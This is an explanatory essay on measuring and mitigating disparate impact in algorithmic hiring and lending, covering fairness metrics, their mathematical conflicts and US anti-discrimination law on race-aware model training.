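Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formula in a 2015 paper, but most of the paper is about how to audit a secret program that an employer uses to make decisions. The auditor has the data but not the program, and wants to know whether the ratio of the groups' selection rates could be 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the auditor try to predict each person's group from the other features. If this is impossible, no program that relies only on those features can select the groups at very different rates.

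A model can select groups at unequal rates even when it doesn't use the protected attribute, so checking that the attribute was deleted is not enough. Besse and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a common and simple classifier, on the Adult data. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 0.25 when the model used the protected attributes and 0.27 when it did not, a difference well within the margin of error. The ratio in the data was 0.36, so both versions of the model widened the existing gap.

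To measure how well he predicts, Bob needs something other than the ordinary error rate. If 10% of applicants belong to the minority, he can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "majority". The *balanced error rate*, or BER, avoids this by averaging the error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ [P(guess majority | minority) + P(guess minority | majority)]

Always guessing "majority" gives a BER of ½, the same as tossing a coin, and perfect prediction gives 0.

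Feldman and colleagues prove that a data set admits disparate impact, in their sense of a ratio of 0.8 or less, exactly when someone can predict the protected attribute from the other features with a BER of at most 1/2 − β/8. Here β is the minority's selection rate. The proof turns decisions into guesses. Suppose Alice's program selects a share β of the minority and a share *s* of the majority. Bob guesses that everyone the program selects belongs to the majority and everyone it rejects belongs to the minority. He is wrong about a share β of the minority and a share 1 − *s* of the majority, so

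BER = (β + 1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2 − (*s* − β)/2

If the ratio is 0.8 or less, *s* is at least 1.25β. The difference *s* − β is then at least β/4, so the BER is at most 1/2 − β/8. Conversely, if Bob can guess with a BER that low, a program that selects everyone he assigns to the majority has a ratio of 0.8 or less. In the engineering example, where the program selects 50% of men and 25% of women, guessing sex from the decisions gives a BER of 0.375, which is below the threshold of 0.469.

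As the formula shows, the BER of these guesses depends only on the difference in selection rates. The theorem therefore converts a difference into a ratio, and the conversion depends on β. Del Barrio and colleagues restate the theorem for one classifier at a time, with β as that classifier's own selection rate for the minority. Data that are safe for a program that selects many people may not be safe for one that selects few. Suppose the lowest achievable BER is 0.48, so that no program using these features can produce a difference of more than 4 percentage points. A program that selects 25% of the minority can then select at most 29% of the majority, for a ratio of 0.86. But a program that selects 2% of the minority might select 6% of the majority, for a ratio of 0.33.

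Feldman and colleagues worry that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it does not hire, which would lower β and make its discrimination harder to detect. But this would fool only an auditor who relied on the prediction test, because the ratio also falls with β.

The test also depends on Bob's skill, because failing to predict group membership with a weak method proves little. Feldman and colleagues used a classifier adapted to minimise the BER and tried it on three data sets: the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute, German Credit with age, and the exam results of 118 New Haven firefighters with race. They made 21 versions of each, most of them altered to make group membership harder to predict, and trained three kinds of model on them. When a version passed the test, the models' ratios were above 0.8 except in a few borderline cases, which Feldman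 and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating β. Failing the test is less informative than passing it, because it shows only that some program could use the features to produce a low ratio, and Alice's program may not do so.

### Repairing the features

If the data fail the test, Feldman and colleagues propose changing the features so that they no longer reveal a person's group, while leaving the labels unchanged. For each feature, their method ranks each person within their own group and replaces their value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution. When there are two groups, this distribution is halfway between theirs.

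In an invented example, women's scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair maps both groups' scores to a common distribution with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 is two standard deviations above the male average, so his repaired score is 625. A woman with 750 is equally far above the female average and also gets 625. The repair preserves the order within each group but can change the order between groups. A woman who originally scored 625 falls to about 531, below the repaired score of the man she had outscored by 125 points.

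A partial repair moves each value only some of the way. If λ is the amount of repair, from 0 to 1, then in one version

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Developers may prefer this partial repair because full repair can destroy useful information. On the German Credit dataset, full repair left predictions no better than guessing.

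Repairing one feature at a time can miss differences in how features combine. Suppose half of each group has a diploma and half of each group has long experience, but in one group the same people have both, while in the other nobody does. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing them separately changes nothing, and an employer that requires both selects half of one group and none of the other. Del Barrio and colleagues instead move whole combinations of features to a common distribution, the *Wasserstein barycentre*, chosen so that people's data move as little as possible overall. Any classifier trained on data fully repaired this way has a selection-rate ratio of 1. Researchers still use the method, and *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares ways of computing the barycentre partly by how well they close gaps in selection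 rates. Neural-network methods tended to preserve accuracy but leave some of the gap.

### An example with a perfect predictor

Equal selection rates can conflict with accurate decisions. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B are qualified, and a program selects exactly the qualified applicants. Its selection rates are 50% for A and 30% for B, a ratio of 0.6.

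Other fairness criteria take account of who is qualified. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two of them using the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of qualified people whom the program selects, and the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom it selects. *Equalised odds* requires both rates to be the same in every group, while *equal opportunity* requires only the TPR to be the same. A third criterion, *calibration within groups*, requires scores to match the share of people who are qualified, so that in each group, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The perfect predictor satisfies all three criteria. The table shows what happens if the employer changes its decisions to reach a ratio of 0.8.

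| | Perfect predictor | Also selects 100 unqualified members of B | Rejects 125 qualified members of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from A and B | 500 and 300 | 500 and 400 | 375 and 300 |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR in A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 75% and 100% |
| FPR in A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 14% | 0% and 0% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified, in A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 75% | 100% and 100% |

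Selecting 100 more members of B, all unqualified, preserves equal opportunity but violates equalised odds, because no unqualified members of A are selected. Rejecting 125 qualified members of A violates both criteria. If the employer has exactly 800 places to fill, it must replace 56 qualified members of A with 56 unqualified members of B. Full demographic parity requires 200 mistakes, in any combination of selecting unqualified members of B and rejecting qualified members of A.

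Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, which they think can hardly be discriminatory, and that it permits plainly unfair decisions. For example, an employer could select 300 qualified members of A but choose 300 members of B at random, only about 90 of whom would be qualified. The ratio of selection rates would be 1, but qualified members of A would have twice the chance of being selected that qualified members of B had. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice when there is little training data about one group. *Classification* points out that such hiring would also give B a record of poor performance, which might count against its members later.

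The perfect-predictor objection applies to demographic parity but not to disparate impact as a legal standard, because an employer who selected exactly the qualified applicants could easily justify a selection-rate ratio of 0.6.

Calibrated scores can still lead to very unequal selection rates. A program with no useful information about individuals might give everyone their group's base rate as a score, 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. These scores are calibrated within each group, but a threshold of 0.4 selects everyone in A and nobody in B.

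### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict between equalised odds and demographic parity isn't limited to perfect predictors. A program selects some qualified people and some unqualified people, so if *p* is a group's base rate, its selection rate *s* is

*s* = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(TPR − FPR)

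When base rates differ, a program with equal error rates in both groups can have equal selection rates only if TPR = FPR, which means that it selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, as a random draw would. In the example, a program with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups selects 45% of A and 31% of B, for a ratio of 0.69. A program with equal error rates can reach 0.8 in this example only if its FPR is at least a third of its TPR, such as an FPR of 30% with a TPR of 90%. Equal opportunity is easier to combine with demographic parity because it allows the FPR to differ between groups.

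The same equation shows how a fixed program's selection rates change when the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies cases where base rates change but, within each group, the mix of features among qualified people and among unqualified people stays the same. The TPR and FPR then stay constant, so a program that satisfied equalised odds still does. Demographic parity is generally lost unless the changes in the two groups cancel out. If B's base rate rose from 30% to 40%, the program with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% would select 38% of B, and its ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.84. It would go from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it without any change in how it treats qualified or unqualified applicants.

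Calibration conflicts with demographic parity when groups have different base rates, because the average of a calibrated score within a group equals that group's base rate. The groups must therefore have different average scores. A developer can still equalise selection rates by using a lower threshold for one group, but then the share of qualified people must differ between the groups among those the program selects, those it rejects, or both.

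Two better-known incompatibility results do not involve demographic parity at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider calibration within groups together with two balance conditions: qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. It is easy to see why in the example. Let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* the average score of unqualified people. Since calibration makes the group averages 0.5 and 0.3,

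0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.3

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately satisfying the conditions requires something close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. They distinguish these conditions from statistical parity, which they regard as often "neither feasible nor desirable" in uses such as medical testing.

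Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, concerns decisions instead of average scores. *Predictive parity* requires that the people a program classifies as positive be right for that class equally often in each group. If PPV is that share, then

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If the positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) are the same in both groups but the base rate *p* is not, the false positive rate (FPR) must differ, unless there are no false positives at all. Chouldechova applies this to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The program's maker replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning equal PPV. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white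 defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Chouldechova uses "disparate impact" in her title to mean harsher penalties for one group, which can follow from unequal error rates. She sets demographic parity aside because she finds it hard to justify for predicting crime, though well suited to hiring and university admissions. Her theorem is therefore not a reason to reject equal selection rates. The argument against combining them with equal error rates comes from the equation for *s*.

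### Two proposed replacements

Some researchers have tried to keep the comparison of selection rates but allow for differences in base rates. Biswas and Mukherjee (2019), in *Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality*, object to using 0.8 for every population. If 80% of one group and 60% of another are qualified, the ratio of base rates is 0.75, and insisting on 0.8 may harm the group with more qualified members. Their criterion, *proportional equality*, requires the ratio of selection rates to be close to the ratio of base rates:

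| *p*₂/*p*₁ − *s*₂/*s*₁ | ≤ ε

A perfect classifier always satisfies proportional equality, because its selection rates equal the base rates. On the Adult dataset, the ratio of base rates was 0.36. A classifier that only minimised errors had a selection ratio of 0.20, while one built for proportional equality had a ratio of 0.38. The second classifier therefore did not widen the gap already in the records, but under this criterion a ratio far below 0.8 counts as correct.

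To apply the criterion to new people, a developer needs their base rate before knowing which of them are qualified. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020) address this in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*. One method they describe rearranges the equation for *s*:

*p* = (*s* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

If a program with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% selects 31% of group B, the estimated base rate is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 30%. This works only if the error rates measured on old data still hold. Base rates can change. In the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate among white defendants was 32.7% for those screened in 2013 and 63.6% for those screened in 2014. Biswas and Mukherjee's system trains several classifiers for each group and picks the one whose selection rate is closest to the estimated base rate.

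The *Objective Fairness Index* measures differences instead of ratios. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), who propose it in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, start from the principle that a correct assessment by a job-related test is not discriminatory. They define a group's marginal benefit as the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the size of the group. This equals its selection rate minus its base rate. The index is one group's marginal benefit minus the other's, or

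(*s*₁ − *p*₁) − (*s*₂ − *p*₂)

A positive value indicates bias in favour of group 1. Briscoe and Gebremedhin suggest tolerating values between −0.3 and 0.3 at most, and a narrower range for programs expected to be fairly accurate. The ±0.3 range comes from the standard deviation of the index over all possible combinations of correct and incorrect decisions.

The index can reveal bias against a group with a high selection rate. In a test on census records from Georgia, one model predicted employment for Pacific Islanders more often than for most other groups. The model favoured them in seven of eight comparisons when measured by the ratio, but in only two when measured by the index, because its predictions were low relative to how many of them actually had jobs.

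The perfect predictor in the 500/300 example satisfies both replacement criteria, but so do some much worse rules. In the table, a positive index means the rule favours A.

| Rule | Selected from A and B | Ratio | Gap under proportional equality | Objective Fairness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 500 and 300 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Also selects 100 unqualified members of B | 500 and 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
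| Rejects 125 qualified members of A | 375 and 300 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.125 |
| Draws 500 from A and 300 from B by lot | 500 and 300 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Selects all qualified members of A and nobody from B | 500 and 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The lottery scores perfectly on both measures because its errors cancel out. It selects about 250 unqualified members of A and rejects about 250 qualified ones, and in B it makes about 210 errors of each kind. A qualified member of A has a 50% chance of selection and a qualified member of B has a 30% chance, so the lottery violates equal opportunity. The last rule is even more unfair to B, yet its index is at the edge of the widest range that Briscoe and Gebremedhin would tolerate. Proportional equality detects that rule if ε is less than 0.6.

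Briscoe and Gebremedhin defend their index partly by applying it to figures similar to those in the New Haven firefighters' case. The index is −0.06 when the city uses its promotion exam results and 0.22 when it discards them, which fits the Supreme Court's ruling that discarding them was unlawful. But 0.22 is also within the widest tolerance. The comparison also assumes that the exam correctly identifies who deserves promotion.

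Both replacements, like equalised odds and calibration, depend on accurate labels. Suppose 500 members of B are qualified, but biased managers have recorded 200 of them as unqualified. A program that reproduces the records exactly selects 500 people from A and 300 from B. Judged by those records, it satisfies equalised odds, equal opportunity, calibration and proportional equality, and its index is 0, even though it rejects 200 qualified members of B and no qualified members of A. Only the ratio of 0.6 indicates a problem, and it would be the same if the records were correct.

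## How disparate impact differs from equal treatment

An employer can shrink a gap in selection rates by treating people differently because of their race or sex. That would be *disparate treatment*, the other main kind of discrimination in American law, and equal treatment is its absence. People who want a hiring program to treat men and women equally may mean any of three things:

- Nobody chose the program in order to disadvantage one sex.
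- The program does not use sex as an input.
- The program applies the same rule to everyone.

A program can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as the engineering company shows.

| What the company does | No intent to disadvantage? | Sex not used? | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires five unbroken years because it thinks they predict good work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires five unbroken years in order to keep women out | No | Yes | Yes |
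| Requires five years from men and three from women, to bring selection rates closer | Disputed | No | No |
| Lets a model learn what a career break predicts for each sex | Yes | No | Disputed |

A company that adopts the five-year rule to keep women out commits disparate treatment, even though the rule does not mention sex. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) describes the software equivalent: a developer finds close proxies for race and trains a model to exclude the people who have them. If the company sincerely believes that unbroken employment predicts good work, the women can challenge the rule only as disparate impact. Knowing that the rule disadvantages women does not by itself amount to intent. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) explains that in constitutional cases, the Supreme Court asks whether a government adopted a rule "because of" its effect on a group or only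 "in spite of" it.

When a government classifies people by race, even to help a disadvantaged group, courts generally apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling public interest and means closely fitted to it. Private employers are instead subject to Title VII, under which a plaintiff must show that the employer acted against them because of a protected attribute.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the disparity

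Many developers aim for equal treatment by deleting the protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) uses a simplified example to show why this can achieve nothing. American law forbids lenders to refuse loans because of marital status, so a bank predicts default from whether an applicant has changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Each fact explains half of the variation in default risk. But when a statistician adds marital status to the model, marital status explains all of the variation and the other two facts explain none, which shows that the bank's model had been using them as proxies for divorce.

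Fagan argues that the bank should drop such proxies whenever another model predicts equally well without them. In his example, the bank finds that military service predicts default just as well and is unrelated to marital status, though he admits that real lenders are unlikely to find such a substitute.

Deleting the attribute can also widen a gap, because the same fact may predict different outcomes in different groups. Suppose the engineering company replaces its five-year rule with a program that selects anyone more likely than not to do well. People with unbroken careers still qualify, and those with long breaks still do not. That leaves 100 women and 150 men with short breaks, of whom 60% of the women and 40% of the men would do well. If the program does not use sex as an input, it rejects all 250, because only 120 of them, or 48%, would do well. The selection rates stay at 50% for men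 and 25% for women. If the program does use sex, it selects the 100 women, which raises the women's rate to 50%, and it makes 20 fewer mistakes.

If the percentages had been reversed, the blind program would have selected all 250 people, for a ratio of 0.67, and the program that was given each person's sex would have selected only the men, for a ratio of 0.33. The effect of hiding sex therefore depends on the data. Gillis and Spiess (2019), whom Kim cites, found that excluding characteristics such as race increased pricing gaps in mortgage lending.

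The version that uses sex as an input seems fairer to women with short breaks, but a man with the same record as one of them might object that the company rejected him for being a man. The version that ignores sex would have rejected him too. Whether he has a legal complaint depends on which meaning of equal treatment a court adopts.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and the ban on adjusting scores

The Supreme Court faced a direct conflict between the two standards in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters had done better as a group than Black firefighters on the New Haven promotion exam. The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it promoted nobody and decided to develop a different exam. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment and won five to four.

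New Haven gave every candidate the same exam, marked it the same way, and discarded everyone's results, whatever their race. The Court still found disparate treatment because the city had acted on the racial pattern of the results. An employer may do this to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A low ratio is not enough, because the employer might still be able to justify the test. An employer in New Haven's position therefore has to find out whether the test is defensible before abandoning it.

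The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, also limits how employers can even out results. They may not adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. When done by race, this is called *race-norming*. The feature repair that Feldman and colleagues propose turns a man's 500 and a woman's 750 into the same 625. If an employer applies it to test scores, it looks very much like what the Act forbids. The ban covers only hiring and promotion. Kim thinks it might not cover a program that reads résumés, because the program does not give applicants a task. By that reasoning, games such as those of pymetrics are more likely to count as tests.

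### Does disparate impact push employers toward quotas?

Under these rules, an employer with a suspicious gap may be liable if it keeps the gap and also if it closes the gap in the wrong way. Critics say this creates the pressure toward quotas that the Supreme Court warned of in *Wards Cove*. Justice Scalia, concurring in *Ricci*, wrote that the disparate impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales" and predicted a war between them and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Office of Legal Counsel treats *Ricci* as evidence of the pressure toward quotas, because New Haven discarded its exam even though it could not show that it was likely to be liable.

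The usual reply is that employers can keep a test they can justify, or look for another that works as well with a smaller gap. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, point out that the doctrine gives at least as much weight to the employer's justification as to the disparity. New Haven itself set out to write a new exam rather than impose a quota.

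The reply works best when the requirement that causes the gap is a poor one. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma rule and hired more Black workers without losing any competence. But Banks and colleagues argue that with accurate models, removing barriers may no longer mean choosing better people. If groups differ in the outcome that a model predicts, greater accuracy may increase the gap, and no equally accurate model will remove it. The employer must then rely on its justification for using the model. Switching to a less accurate model with a smaller gap risks a claim like the one New Haven lost.

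### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

Some computer scientists have tried to satisfy both standards with methods that use the protected attribute during training but produce a model that does not take it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods *disparate learning processes*. The best-known example is by Zafar and colleagues (2017). A selection rate is hard to control directly during training because it changes only when somebody crosses the threshold. Zafar and colleagues instead limit a smoother quantity that tracks the correlation between the protected attribute and the model's predictions. They then train the model to be as accurate as possible within that limit.

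Lipton and colleagues compare this approach with openly using a different threshold for each group. They start with the most accurate rule, which is to select everyone with more than a 50% chance of success. If *p* is a person's chance of success, reversing the decision about them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2*p* − 1|. Selecting a woman with a 45% chance therefore lowers that number by 0.1, while selecting one with a 30% chance lowers it by 0.4. To narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy, a decision-maker would select the women just below the threshold, reject the men just above it, or do some of each. This amounts to setting one threshold for women and another for men.

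A group-blind model can never do better than separate thresholds for each group. Suppose both methods select the same number of women and the same number of men. Separate thresholds pick the people with the best chances in each group. The blind model must either pick the same people or replace some of them with people whose chances are lower. This also holds if the developer may not reject any woman the original model would have selected.

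Lipton and colleagues also consider the case where some function *g* can compute a person's sex *z* exactly from the other features *x*. Any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) can then be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which does not take sex as an input. A flexible enough model can thus apply separate thresholds for men and women while appearing not to use sex. They argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly.

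### Hair length and other experiments

When the features only partly reveal sex, a blind model can infer it only imperfectly, which can hurt the people the model is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 invented job candidates, half of them women. Past hiring depended only on years of experience, which averaged 11 for men and 5 for women. The data also include hair length, which is irrelevant to the job, but women tend to have longer hair.

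An ordinary classifier learned to select applicants by experience. It was 96% accurate and selected women at 0.26 times the rate of men. The method of Zafar and colleagues raised this ratio to 1.05, but accuracy fell to 74% because the model had begun to favor applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience and selected long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired before. Separate thresholds for women and men would have selected the most experienced applicants of each sex.

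Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible employer would record hair length. They designed the example to make the problem easy to see. They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An ordinary model trained on these labels had a ratio of 0.71. The blind method of Zafar and colleagues raised it to at most 0.776. Separate thresholds reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, and about 1 with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The blind method changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

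A small number of women were harmed in this experiment. The larger practical difference was that the blind method stopped improving well short of equal rates. Results on five public data sets were mixed. In the table, the ratio compares women with men, or married people with unmarried people. The last column shows the ratio that separate thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the blind method.

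| Prediction and attribute | Ordinary model: ratio (accuracy) | Zafar and colleagues' method: ratio (accuracy) | Separate thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 0.31 (85%) | 0.29 (85%) | 0.53 |
| Response to marketing, marital status | 0.82 (89%) | 1.02 (89%) | 1.00 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.88 (82%) | 0.85 (74%) | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves, marital status | 0.65 (87%) | 0.69 (86%) | 1.00 |
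| Customer leaves, marital status | 0.49 (80%) | 0.84 (79%) | 1.00 |

The blind method did well on the marketing data and much better than no intervention on the customer data, but it made the ratio slightly worse on the income and credit data. Some of these failures come from the approximation that Zafar and colleagues use, and a better blind method might avoid them. Being flagged as likely to default is also not obviously a benefit, so several of these tests measure the accuracy lost in achieving parity without showing that anyone was treated more fairly.

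Lipton and colleagues conclude that using the attribute openly sacrifices less accuracy for the same gain in parity. It also keeps the members of each group ranked by predicted success, and policymakers can more easily understand and debate a pair of thresholds than a setting inside a training procedure. They add that blind methods give developers a perverse incentive to collect features that reveal sex or race but have nothing to do with the job, because these features help the model equalise its selection rates.

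### The case for group-blind methods

The strongest reason to prefer a blind method is that the more accurate alternative may be illegal. The ban on different cut-offs seems to rule out separate thresholds for any hiring program that counts as a test. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, say that giving a finished hiring model demographic information, or building a separate model for each group, is likely illegal in the United States, so they alter only the training data. Several screening-tool vendors advertise that they use protected attributes in training but not in decisions, which Kim takes as a way to signal compliance.

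A blind model also treats people with identical records the same way, which is what many people mean by equal treatment. With separate thresholds for men and women, a rejected man can see that he would have got the interview if he had been a woman. The short-haired women in the hair example also have a grievance, but it is that hair length is a bad criterion, and every short-haired man with the same experience shares it.

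A blind model also has a practical advantage, because a developer can train it on the records of people who have stated their race and then use it on everyone. Separate thresholds require knowing each new applicant's race, and only 40% of pymetrics applicants stated theirs.

Lipton and colleagues' proof concerns accuracy, so it does not address these points. It also assumes that the developer knows each person's true chance of success, which Lipton and colleagues recognise is hard to estimate from unrepresentative data. Label bias would distort the estimates further. Still, a blind method has little moral advantage if it works by reconstructing sex from other features. Kim considers its legal status uncertain in that case, even when the developer only wants to reduce a disparity.

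### Is it disparate treatment to choose training data by race?

Developers can also use race earlier, by collecting more records from one group, copying some existing records, or giving some records more weight. An applicant's race then doesn't affect how the finished model evaluates their application, but race has still affected the model itself, and a model trained without these adjustments might have selected different people.

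In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts will probably see many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". They focus on government, and on university admissions cases that required individual consideration and rejected fixed numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. They look for a defence in government contracting law, which has long permitted explicit preferences, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In Kim's summary of the defence, a public body would have to show that its own past discrimination contributed to the disparity and that its remedy fits the harm.

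Bent (2020) takes a similar starting position on private employers in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*. By Kim's account, he thinks that adding a race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment, and that one could prove it by removing the constraint and checking whether a rejected applicant would then succeed. The employer's best defence would be a lawful affirmative action plan, which must address a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs without needlessly harming other workers.

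Kim objects that these scholars try to excuse discrimination before establishing that there is any. Employers may lawfully advertise more widely to attract minority applicants, even though this lowers everyone else's chances. She sees collecting extra data about a poorly represented group in much the same way. If supervisors have underrated Black employees who were equally productive, an employer may drop those ratings from the training data, because white employees have no right to benefit from them. Kim also defends oversampling, because the employer does not rely on race when it decides about a particular applicant. But she thinks methods that aim for fixed proportions of each group probably violate the law.

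She also doubts that Bent's comparison can prove causation, because no single model is the correct one to compare with the race-aware model. Developers choose among many data sets, features and training procedures, and researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change the decision about someone else. A rejected white applicant may therefore be unable to show that race-aware training caused his rejection.

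This argument is convincing when a developer considers race from the beginning, but less so once a model is finished. Suppose an employer tests a model, dislikes the racial gap, reweights the data and trains it again. The employer could compare the new results with the original ones and list everyone whose result changed. Banks and colleagues use almost the same case to show how a court might extend *Ricci* to AI.

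Oversampling also covers practices that differ more than Kim's discussion suggests. Copying all the records of a small group leaves its share of favourable labels unchanged. Hickman and colleagues copied only the records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed the employer's screening, in some runs until those groups had a higher pass rate than white applicants in the training data. It is harder to describe this as merely making up for missing records. If the original labels were fair, this copying teaches the model something false in order to change its selections.

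Hellman defends race-aware training and argues that even a finished model may sometimes use race. She accepts that different thresholds for Black and white people are disparate treatment. But suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A model could use race to decide whether to consider housing, so that everyone is judged by the facts relevant to them.

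Hellman supports this with two lines of cases. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal trial court allowed the census to ask about race, because collecting information is different from using it to treat people differently. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), an appeals court allowed police to search for a Black suspect after a victim had described one, because they were relying on the victim's description and not on a generalisation about Black people. She infers that a use of race is disparate treatment only if it has a fairly direct effect and relies on a generalisation about a racial group.

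The census case helps developers who want to record race and audit their models. The police case is a weaker analogy for prediction, because a witness describes one person, whereas a model that ignores housing for Black defendants relies on what has generally been true of Black defendants. Hellman replies that the generalisation is about housing, given a person's race, but a sceptical judge could easily call that a generalisation about race. She cautions that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either kind of case. Her requirement of a direct effect helps developers more if they only change the training data, since race is then one step further from the decision.

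### What courts have decided

No decision settles the question for training data. Kim found no case on the exact point in 2022, and Banks and colleagues still treated it as a hypothetical in September 2026. The closest precedents concern exams. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by white and Latino police officers over an entrance exam that the county had redesigned to reduce the adverse impact on minority candidates. The challengers won in *Ricci*, but New Haven had discarded an exam that firefighters had already taken, and Kim emphasises that they had spent months preparing for it. Applicants rarely study for a model that processes their records, so she thinks *Ricci* has little bearing on an employer that changes its model for future applicants.

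The Supreme Court's later decisions make that reading less secure. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended race-conscious university admissions as then practised. It found that the programmes lacked measurable goals and an end point, and used race as a negative for some applicants. Universities may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, for example if the applicant has shown courage in facing discrimination. But the Court added that they may not do indirectly what they cannot do directly. Fagan takes this to forbid the deliberate use of proxies to exclude a group, but to let universities recruit by family income and other race-neutral criteria that happen to correlate with race.

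The ruling did not concern Title VII or the selection of training data, so its importance for them depends on how widely courts treat race-conscious aims as suspect. The Court has not held that a neutral policy is discriminatory merely because the people who adopted it wanted more racial balance. In 2024 it declined to hear a case raising that issue about school admissions in Fairfax County, Virginia, over a dissent by Justice Alito. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it narrowed the Voting Rights Act's protection against discriminatory effects and focused on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues say that the decision leaves Title VII's provisions in place but worry that courts could apply its reasoning more widely.

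The Office of Legal Counsel already takes the view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it disadvantages the group that loses places. A judge who agreed could find disparate treatment in reweighted training data even if the finished model does not use race. The developer's reason for changing the data would then matter a great deal. A hospital that collects more images of dark skin because its program misses cancers there can cite the missed cancers as its reason. An employer that keeps reweighting its data until the ratio passes 0.8 has left a record of trying to change the racial balance, with little evidence of any other purpose.

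## What equal outcomes cost and whether they are the right aim

An employer that adjusts its model until the selection-rate ratio passes 0.8 changes which applicants it selects. If the original scores were accurate, the new recruits will perform somewhat worse on average than the applicants they replaced. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is and whether anyone can measure it from records that may be biased. They also disagree about whether equal selection rates are the right aim, because an organisation can achieve them in ways that help nobody.

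### Why accurate scores favour a single threshold

A decision-maker who trusts a model's scores has no reason to hold different groups to different thresholds. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows this for judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant is then worth *p* − *c* on average. A judge who wants the greatest total benefit detains everyone whose *p* is above *c*, regardless of race, and releases everyone else.

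A court that detains everyone above a single risk threshold will generally detain different shares of different groups, sometimes even when their average risk is the same. For example, everyone in one group might have a 20% risk, while another group is split evenly between people at 5% and people at 35%. Both groups average 20%, but with a threshold of 30%, the court would detain nobody from the first group and half of the second.

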